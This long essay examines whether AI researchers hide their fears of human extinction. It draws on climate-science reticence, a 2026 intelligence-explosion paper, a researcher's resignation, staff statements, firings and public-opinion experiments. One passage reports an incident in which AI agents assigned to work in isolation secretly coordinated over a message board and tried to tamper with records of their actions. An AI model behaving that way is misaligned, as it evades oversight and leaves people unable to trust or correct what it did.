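Climate scientists have argued about the same bargain for decades and, unlike AI researchers, they have a record of predictions to check. The best-known complaint comes from James Hansen, a NASA climatologist. In a lawsuit that car makers brought against California's air regulator, their lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen couldn't, although glaciologists had expressed deep concern to him in conversation and by email.

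Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, criticised "scientific reticence", scientists' reluctance to state alarming conclusions they think are probably right. He traced part of it to what he called the John Mercer effect. In 1978 Mercer suggested that warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that those who preached caution did better at winning grants. After he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy criticised it and reversed a decision to fund his research. He also thought journals more readily accept papers that don't push too far and are "larded with caveats".

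Hansen illustrates the gap between scientists' private and public views with a conference in the late 1980s, soon after he had told Congress that human activity was warming the planet. Participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there. They had not held such a ballot, so they were guessing at one another's views. They were bothered by "a scientist telling congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

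The defenders of restraint had a good case. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm this century and left out rapid changes in the flow of ice. Richard Alley, one of its lead authors, said people had urged the panel to extrapolate, "but we dug our heels in", because they didn't know enough to give an answer. Hansen was willing to extrapolate. If the ice sheets added 1 cm in the decade from 2005 and twice as much in each decade that followed, the total after n decades would be

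1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 cm,

which comes to 511 cm after nine decades. He admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time. In 2021 the IPCC projected 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under very high emissions and could not rule out about two metres. That is well above its 2007 range and well below Hansen's five metres, so each side can claim some vindication.

Hansen also admitted that he didn't see how to prove that reticence existed. His evidence was his own experience and his impression of colleagues. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, took the sounder approach of comparing forecasts with what happened. If scientists were merely uncertain, they should err about equally in both directions. Brysse and colleagues argued that scientists had instead under-predicted at least some of the main features of warming, particularly in the IPCC's reports on physical science.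 They called this "erring on the side of least drama", and examined cases such as Arctic ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggested the norms of science itself, including restraint, objectivity and dispassion, as possible causes. If they are right, scientists can understate a danger by following these norms, even when they don't fear anyone's reaction.

The comparison gives worried AI researchers some support, but it fails in important ways. Nobody can run Brysse's test on forecasts of extinction, which matter most, because there is no record of extinctions to compare them with. Researchers can test forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and those have a mixed record. The field's founders erred towards drama when they promised human-level machines within twenty years. More recently, AI Impacts found that researchers had moved their expected dates earlier, which fits either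 a habit of caution or surprise at fast progress.

Hansen could also point to satellite measurements showing that Greenland and Antarctica were losing ice, but no comparably direct evidence connects present AI systems to extinction. When Yampolskiy accuses sceptics of rejecting a "scientific consensus", he means a consensus within the AI safety community. Most of its members joined because they were already worried, whereas climate scientists didn't have to believe in dangerous warming before they took up meteorology.

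### Pressure on the critics

Sceptics can face pressure too. Yampolskiy lists remedies for what he regards as misinformation, including risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion to "create reputation costs" for those who spread it. In a department or institute where most people fear AGI, this would damage the reputations of those who don't.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, and in December 2021 they published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field. They argued that the field relied too heavily on one set of values, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", and that a small, unrepresentative group should not decide which risks matter to humanity. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish and whether the paper would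 cost them and their institutions funding from effective altruists. She also thought that reviewers had demanded far more proof from them than from authors with more orthodox views.

Critics who replied on the forum thought the paper's arguments were weak, and said that reviewers are supposed to be tough on drafts. Others pointed out that effective altruists often invite criticism. A reviewer could sincerely find a paper weak and also judge it more harshly because it threatens his field. Hansen, Yampolskiy and Cremer all describe a higher standard for unwelcome conclusions, but in each case an opponent can answer that the conclusion needed better support. Settling the question would require sending reviewers two papers of equal quality with opposite conclusions.

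### What academics publish now

By the mid-2020s, leading journals no longer avoided the subject. In May 2024, *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", by Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Krueger and others. In March 2026, it published an article with "the next intelligence explosion" in its title, and *Nature* published work on automating AI research from end to end. Other work, such as Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), has circulated outside the journals.

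GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, released the most prominent of these papers, by Chan and colleagues, on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They return to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which they define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

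The explosion in AI progress might not last, because new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues represent this with r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and speeds up for as long as r is above 1. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

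The paper also describes what would defeat its argument. If researchers need ever larger experiments to keep up with ever larger models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. This partly answers the case for restraint, because r and the size of experiments can be measured. But much of the necessary data is inside the companies, so outside academics can't measure them until the companies disclose it. The paper asks governments to consider requiring that disclosure.

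Chan and colleagues support their concern about loss of control with a real incident, which is better evidence than a hypothetical robot. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents, assigned to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and then tried to tamper with records of their actions. Chan and colleagues don't estimate the chance that such behaviour would lead to extinction, which they mention at the end of a sentence on possible catastrophes with the qualifier "at the extreme". Like ARCHES, the paper treats human extinction as a possibility that deserves work and leaves its probability open. Olson's (2026) Axios story, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, nevertheless turned the question in the paper's title into a warning from "AI pioneers".

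Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the skeptical AAAI panel of 2009, is also among the 22, and has now put his name to a paper that calls preparing for an intelligence explosion an urgent priority. This looks more like a response to new evidence than an admission of a view he had kept quiet. Hinton gave a similar explanation on 3 October, writing that the idea was old but many researchers at the forefront had only recently come to believe it could happen soon, according to the Chinese journalist 董 in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. Some researchers remain unconvinced, and Yann LeCun took no part in the paper, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* noted.

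Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so they could propose limits on how fast AI companies advance without committing their employers to them. Few employers would object to a chief scientist or a co-founder doing this. A junior researcher who proposed the same limits in her own paper would have neither their standing nor 21 co-authors, and she might also have to find a supervisor willing to let her write it.

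## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the employees who spoke after it in September 2026

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) raised the same worry two months before Chan and colleagues released their paper. More than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed the letter, which warns of "a real risk" that AI will soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. It came out in late July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

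Only one of the five current employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 gave his name. The signatories of the new letter included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and some of Anthropic's co-founders. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for companies to coordinate. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had also wanted to establish common knowledge.

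This letter was easier to sign because it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but doesn't ask anyone to use them yet, and never mentions extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and admired the wording because people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, and that Sam Altman raised it himself on a podcast that week. By August, outsiders therefore knew that many insiders wanted a way to slow AI research, but not how many of them feared for humanity's survival.

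### What Coxon claimed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had worked to make models more capable, whereas many of the employees who had warned about AI before him worked on safety. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself.

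The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes Coxon's claim about silence in full. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it may kill everyone before the decade ends, and that he hears the executives and senior researchers who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. He did not name any of them.

His other statements narrow the claim considerably. International Business Times' *(VIDEO) Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his view that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, the claim about "the people building AI" does not apply to much of the staff at OpenAI, one of the two companies he knew. He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" about the potential for human extinction. Altman and Dario Amodei had signed the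 2023 statement, so neither was hiding the belief that AI might kill everyone.

The private talk Coxon heard seems to have been more urgent than that. Colleagues at Anthropic spoke of "endgame" and "crunch time", and he described a consensus there that the next year or two would be decisive. An executive could tell a reporter that AI carries grave risks and tell a colleague that they have two years left without lying to either, but the reporter's readers would probably picture a distant problem. If Coxon is right, what leaders of these companies say in private differs from what they say in public mostly on how soon the danger will come and how frightened they are, and much less on whether it exists.

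Coxon feared that a company under pressure would cut corners later. He had no secret misconduct to expose, and he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He also said that current models were not clever enough to cause extinction.

### The employees who agreed

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces many of the replies with their times. Eighty-three minutes after Coxon posted about what AI's builders believe, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

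The number was Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, as EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* points out. It was less unusual than it may have seemed to the tens of millions of people who saw it. About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, although none of the survey's three questions had a time limit as short as ten years.

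Jason Wolfe of OpenAI answered Hubinger about three hours later. He didn't know what probability to give "literal extinction", but he saw several ways for AI to go badly and called the current pace "frankly terrifying". That afternoon Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers and that nobody had a viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that repeatedly improves itself. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, promised a sceptical reader that he and his colleagues really were scared. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone on the planet, and that his job there had been to think about how to stop it.

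More employees spoke publicly over the next few days. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down, and on the Friday Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill us all.

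Hubinger and Kirsch reported their own fear of extinction, while Turner and Marks vouched for what other researchers believe, which is second-hand evidence like Coxon's. Wolfe agreed mainly about the pace, but Zeteo counted him in a headline among nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon", which is much more than he wrote.

### Who had said it before

Coxon was also repeating what better-known people had been saying for years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023, including Hinton's departure from Google and the July letter. Coxon passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", reached about a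 million.

Some of those who backed him had also spoken publicly about the danger for a long time. Hubinger and Turner had published research since 2019 on how AI systems might come to deceive their makers or seek power. Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", had spent years writing about loss of control, but his timeline was new. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

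These three men's views were already public in August, but in September they reached a larger audience. Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of that, since by then the public had already turned against the industry over its data centres. Less prominent employees such as Wolfe and Anna Wang may have been speaking out for the first time, but someone would have to check their earlier posts to find out.

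### The group chats

The best evidence of a gap between what employees say in private and in public comes from messages they never meant for reporters. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, a New York Times report by Isaac and Conger, describes a group chat among Anthropic employees that the newspaper had seen. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote about Coxon's thread. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and thought that was good.

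The chat is more persuasive than an interview because nobody in it was trying to impress a journalist or an investor. But the messages come from two people in one chat of unknown size, and staff who discuss Coxon approvingly there may mostly be people who already agreed with him. "What we've all been saying" might also refer more to the recklessness of the race than to human extinction.

The messages are evidence against pluralistic ignorance, at least within that group. Its members had been telling each other what they thought, so they can't have stayed quiet in public because each imagined that the others disagreed. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, suggested another reason in The Irish Times's version of the report. He said there had long been a "shroud" over the subject because people "were very scared they would be perceived as too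 alarmist, too extreme", but that there was now "a bit of a dam break".

Leahy blamed reputation and did not mention contracts or shares. His explanation fits what Krueger said in 2023 about colleagues mocking him, and it would apply to outsiders as well as to fellow researchers. But Leahy campaigns on this issue, which gives him good reason to prefer an account in which the truth finally comes out.

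Other people in the same report describe fear that had grown, rather than fear that had always been there. Nine employees said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the Hugging Face break-in to discuss what to do. Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said that sober researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed "are now sounding terrified". Coxon said his own change of heart was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until "eventually it kind of snapped". Like Bengio in 2023, he could not have given this warning much earlier, because he had only just begun to want to.

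### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that aims to help employees work together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". She wrote that people at AI companies might be wondering whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage.

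AI workers had organised before, mostly over military contracts. Andrias's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* describes how Google staff campaigned in 2018 against Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, until the company said it would not renew the contract. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work. People who sign such letters are generally willing to criticise their employer. If they said less about extinction, it was probably because the subject itself put them off, as Leahy suggested, or because they didn't share the fear.

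The Google staff in 2018 also had something specific to stop. Even if Anthropic's employees persuaded their company to pause, OpenAI might carry on. The employees' main bargaining power is that they are hard to replace. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies are scared of their staff concluding that "they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

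### The executives' reply

In a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. In a 3,800-word essay published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed him.

Amodei published four days after Coxon resigned, and Coxon may have hastened the result. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed much the same idea in July, so neither company had to reverse its position. Altman also made his offer conditional on rivals slowing too, and executives had some reason to expect that they wouldn't, because Chinese companies were close behind and lawyers worried that an agreement to pause might break competition law. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought companies exaggerated how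 much of the race was a coordination problem, since any of them could stop on its own, according to smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Wiblin describes a later incident that looks worse for Anthropic. He says the company quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government halt a model's training only if it proved to a single court in Washington that there was an imminent risk. The court's order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thought it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would be enough to get an order. Hubinger, who works for Anthropic, had put the risk at more than 10% over ten years.

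Coxon said that executives are more alarmed in private than in public. If Wiblin is right about the bill, Anthropic was in one respect more cautious in public than in private, since its chief executive called for restraint while the company drafted limits on the government's power to impose it. Someone could sincerely hold both positions, wanting companies to slow down together but distrusting a government with the power to stop them. The leaked draft also may not be what Anthropic finally supports.

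### Twelve interviews on camera

That autumn Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on a website called frominside.ai. It had recorded 22 interviews. Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called an absurdly high number.

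The interviews can't show how common such views are, as Palisade acknowledges on the site. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, people with something to say were the most likely to agree, and safety teams were overrepresented. One of the twelve, the former Anthropic employee Jeffrey Ladish, has led Palisade. Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the twelve, had signed the "Right to Warn" letter under their own names two years earlier.

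They do show that a current employee of a frontier AI company can say on camera that his industry has at least a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Nanda discussed the subject while working for Google, whereas Hinton had thought in 2023 that he couldn't do so properly while Google paid him.

### Fear before a share offering

Critics had called the 2023 warnings advertising, and by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had more to advertise because both were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* raised the suspicion that the frominside.ai interviews were advertising too.

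Coxon denied in his thread that the fear was a marketing stunt, and told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have started to vest after six. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he could benefit if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies. But he had just accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and he went on to suggest that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which seems unlikely to help OpenAI's share price.

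Thomas said he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so once the share sale had brought in billions. The question is fair, because nobody can offer Thomas that trade and he will never have to prove that he meant it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, by contrast, told viewers of her frominside.ai interview that they should absolutely be suspicious of what she says, because the lab pays her.

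A better test of the charge is what a company would want its staff to say. A useful advertisement would present AI as immensely powerful and the company as the one that can handle it. Hubinger instead told millions of people that Anthropic didn't know how to align superintelligence, and the employees in the group chat were writing to each other. The charge fits the executives better, because an executive who calls for every company to slow down looks responsible and gives up little unless his rivals agree. He may still believe what he is saying.

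### Why they had waited, and why they stayed

Zeteo's writers also asked the employees, "what took you all so long?" They wondered why Hubinger was announcing that there was no plan for alignment when producing one sounded like his job. They asked Anna Wang whether she bore any responsibility herself.

Nanda said he would leave his job if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought the technology needed real government oversight. Coxon reported that people at Anthropic felt they had to build superintelligence themselves because they trusted nobody else to do it responsibly. He considered this a "hubristic gamble". Nanda's reason is stronger for a safety researcher than for someone who makes models more capable, as Coxon did, because that person is speeding up the thing he fears, whatever he hopes his employer will do with it.

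The wait is harder to explain. Turner had already left Google DeepMind in June, so if he held back over the summer, it wasn't to protect his job. He might have been waiting for others to speak too, or he might have felt that he had said it all before and nobody had listened.

Forlini (2026) complained instead that Coxon left the public anxious without saying what anyone should do. That is a little harsh, because Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban and agreements between companies, and he ended his thread by asking colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions. But he aimed his suggestions at governments and researchers, and an ordinary reader could do very little with them.

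### A hidden consensus or a visible minority

Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls the events of September a "preference cascade" that Coxon set off. Some details fit Granovetter's threshold model very well. Hubinger spoke after Coxon had, and Wolfe then replied to Hubinger. The group chat suggests that at least some employees already held these views before it became easier to voice them.

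The July letter doesn't fit this account well. More than a thousand colleagues had already signed a public warning about loss of control, and that should have been enough company for almost anyone to speak. Perhaps it wasn't because the letter avoided the word "extinction", and people were waiting for someone to use it. Even so, few followed Coxon. If thirty employees posted their agreement with him in September, that would be less than 3% of the number who had signed in July. The others may have agreed in silence, or felt that signing the letter was enough. Some must have thought that talk of extinction was exaggerated.

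Lichtenberg suggests a less flattering mechanism, and it comes from the same economist who gave us preference falsification. With the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Timur Kuran described an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. A related idea, the information cascade, explains how sensible people can end up copying each other. Suppose that a danger is as likely to be real as not, and that each researcher has private evidence which points the right way 60% of the time. One piece of evidence for the danger multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Two researchers speak from their own evidence and both say the danger is real. A third has evidence against it, but when she combines all three pieces, the odds are

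1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.5,

which is a 60% chance that the danger is real. She therefore agrees with them, and so does everyone who comes after her, for the same reason. Ten researchers now seem to agree, on the strength of two people's evidence.

This could easily describe how a claim spreads among people on X who have no other information. It is less convincing for Hubinger, who studies the problem for a living and did not need Coxon's opinion to form his own. Employees may also have better evidence than the rest of us. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they work with new models weeks before the public does and see early data on future models months in advance. If what they saw in the summer of 2026 frightened them, they spoke up then because they had only recently become afraid.

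All three things probably happened, each to different people. Safety researchers who had been worried for years found a huge audience, some quieter colleagues decided it was safe to agree, and others had only recently become afraid. The evidence that most employees of these companies secretly expect a catastrophe is much weaker. Coxon didn't think this was true of OpenAI, and Mowshowitz, who is about as worried as anyone, complained that many people at Anthropic expected to "muddle through".

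The critics also disagreed with one another. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in late September and joked that such departures had become "something of a cliché". He was not very worried about extinction, but he complained that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, publicly called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended the company's habit of releasing models and learning from how people use them as "a massive success". Evidently, staff could both criticize and defend the company in public.

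### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Daily Wire reported that in September Wang had joined Steele in publicly demanding an immediate slowdown.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers. In September its security staff summoned the three and asked for access to their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. A week later it dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the inquiry began after an article about Astra, a new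 OpenAI model whose reasoning is said to be harder for people to follow. The recent arrest of a man accused of bugging its meetings had given OpenAI another reason to worry about secrecy.

The researchers denied breaking any rules. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and he said a manager told him he was being fired over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*, OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, her access to a manager's email. She said the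 company had given her that access for recruitment, and that she had later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it at once.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. In the full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach went beyond what the three had described in their open letter. Nobody outside the company can check this, because OpenAI has not published its findings or named the rules it thinks they broke.

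The known facts don't support the idea that OpenAI punished people for going public. Steele made the same demand as Wang but was not one of the three fired, and the dispute is about private messages and an email account. The researchers also fear that the firings have chilled open discussion inside the company, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports, and that could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who know that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outside safety experts, but not exactly which rule they broke, may decide not to talk to such experts at all.

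## What the public and policymakers infer from experts' silence

If OpenAI's dismissals make its remaining staff warier of outsiders, the public will see only that a few employees have warned about extinction and most have not. People will have to guess what the quiet ones think.

### What a silent researcher probably believes

Suppose 50 out of 100 researchers are worried about AGI, and only worried researchers issue warnings. If a tenth of the worried researchers speak up, five warn the public and 95 stay silent, 45 of whom are worried. The chance that a silent researcher is worried is therefore 45/95, or 47%, compared with 50% for a researcher picked at random. Silence is therefore very weak evidence that a researcher isn't worried.

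Now imagine an observer who thinks speaking out costs little, and that four fifths of the worried would do it. She expects only ten worried people among 60 silent ones, and puts the chance at 17%. If w is the share of researchers who are worried, and s the share of the worried who speak, the formula is

P(worried | silent) = w(1 − s) / (1 − ws).

She is right about w and believes nothing false about AI. The silence misleads her only because she underestimates what it costs to speak.

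She could catch her mistake, since she expected 40 warnings and heard five. But most people don't know how many researchers are worried, so they are more likely to estimate the number from the warnings they hear. If five researchers in a hundred speak, the share who are worried, w, is 0.05/s, where s is the share of worried researchers who speak. Someone who thinks four fifths of the worried speak will conclude that about 6% of the field is worried. A campaigner who thinks only one in twenty dares to speak will conclude that the whole field is worried, an estimate slightly further from the truth than 6%.

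The calculation assumes that people draw conclusions from what experts say or don't say. Psychologists have tested this, mostly on climate change.

### What climate research has measured

People who don't want to study a subject often rely on whether experts agree about it. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* calls this rule of thumb "consensus implies correctness" and adds that people prefer the combined judgement of several experts to that of one.

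Sander van der Linden and colleagues built the "gateway belief" model on this habit. Many people underestimate how far climate scientists agree. According to the model, correcting that mistake makes them more likely to believe in climate change and worry about it, which increases their support for public action. Most of the earlier evidence was correlational, so it couldn't show which belief caused which. Van der Linden's team therefore ran an experiment with about 1,100 Americans, reported in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). They asked participants for their views before and after showing some of them the message that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, but beliefs and support for action moved much less.

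Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how the public understands science, reanalysed the data in 2017. He objected that people who saw the message did not have significantly different beliefs about climate change, or significantly more support for action, than people who had not. Van der Linden's team defended the model and in 2019 reported a replication with more than 6,000 people.

A later test suggests both sides were partly right. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues told some of 10,527 people about that consensus. This made their estimates of scientific agreement more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. It shifted their beliefs about climate change by at most 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly increase support for public action. If the same is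 true of AI risk, experts speaking publicly would correct what the public thinks experts believe, but do much less to change what the public wants.

News coverage can also lower perceived agreement among experts. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites experiments in which people thought scientists agreed less after reading news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space. Such reports misrepresent climate science, but a report that quotes Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun on extinction describes a real disagreement. AI has no equivalent of the 97% consensus among climate scientists. An honest message would be that about half the researchers who answered one survey gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Some readers would find that terrifying, and others would notice that the typical researcher doesn't expect a catastrophe.

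In *Climate of silence* (2016), Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim studied ordinary people's silence about climate change. In their first study, people concerned about climate change were more willing to discuss it if they knew that others were concerned too. In the second, they corrected people's mistaken beliefs about their peers' views, and the concerned participants became more willing to talk. Participants who misjudged their peers expected to look incompetent in a conversation. Fear of being disliked did not explain their reluctance.

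That fits David Krueger's account of colleagues who mocked him for worrying about extinction. But Geiger and Swim measured willingness to talk, which is easier to change than how much people actually talk. Older research on the spiral of silence also found weak results, so the effect is probably modest outside the laboratory.

The closest experiments on AI test how arguments affect experts, not what the public infers from experts' silence. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field randomly assigned each expert one of four readings, including an essay by Stuart Russell on alignment, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. To test the inference from silence, a researcher would have to tell a random half of a sample of the public what AI researchers say anonymously, then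 compare the two halves' views of the danger.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harm

Critics of the 2023 statements said that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. If they are right, experts who keep quiet about extinction are helping the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

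Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

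The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. It was not an exact repeat, because half of the second study's participants were British and all of the third's were American. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with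 that many tests, one nearly significant result is weak evidence.

The experiments refute the simplest version of the complaint, that people stop caring about biased software or lost jobs when they read that AI might end humanity. Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

These experiments don't settle whether attention to extinction risk draws institutions away from present harms. A participant can raise her score for extinction from 4 to 5 and leave bias at 8, because she can care about both. A funder dividing 100 projects between the two has to give up one on bias for each one it adds on extinction, unless its budget grows. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of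 present ones. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also treats the effect on funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

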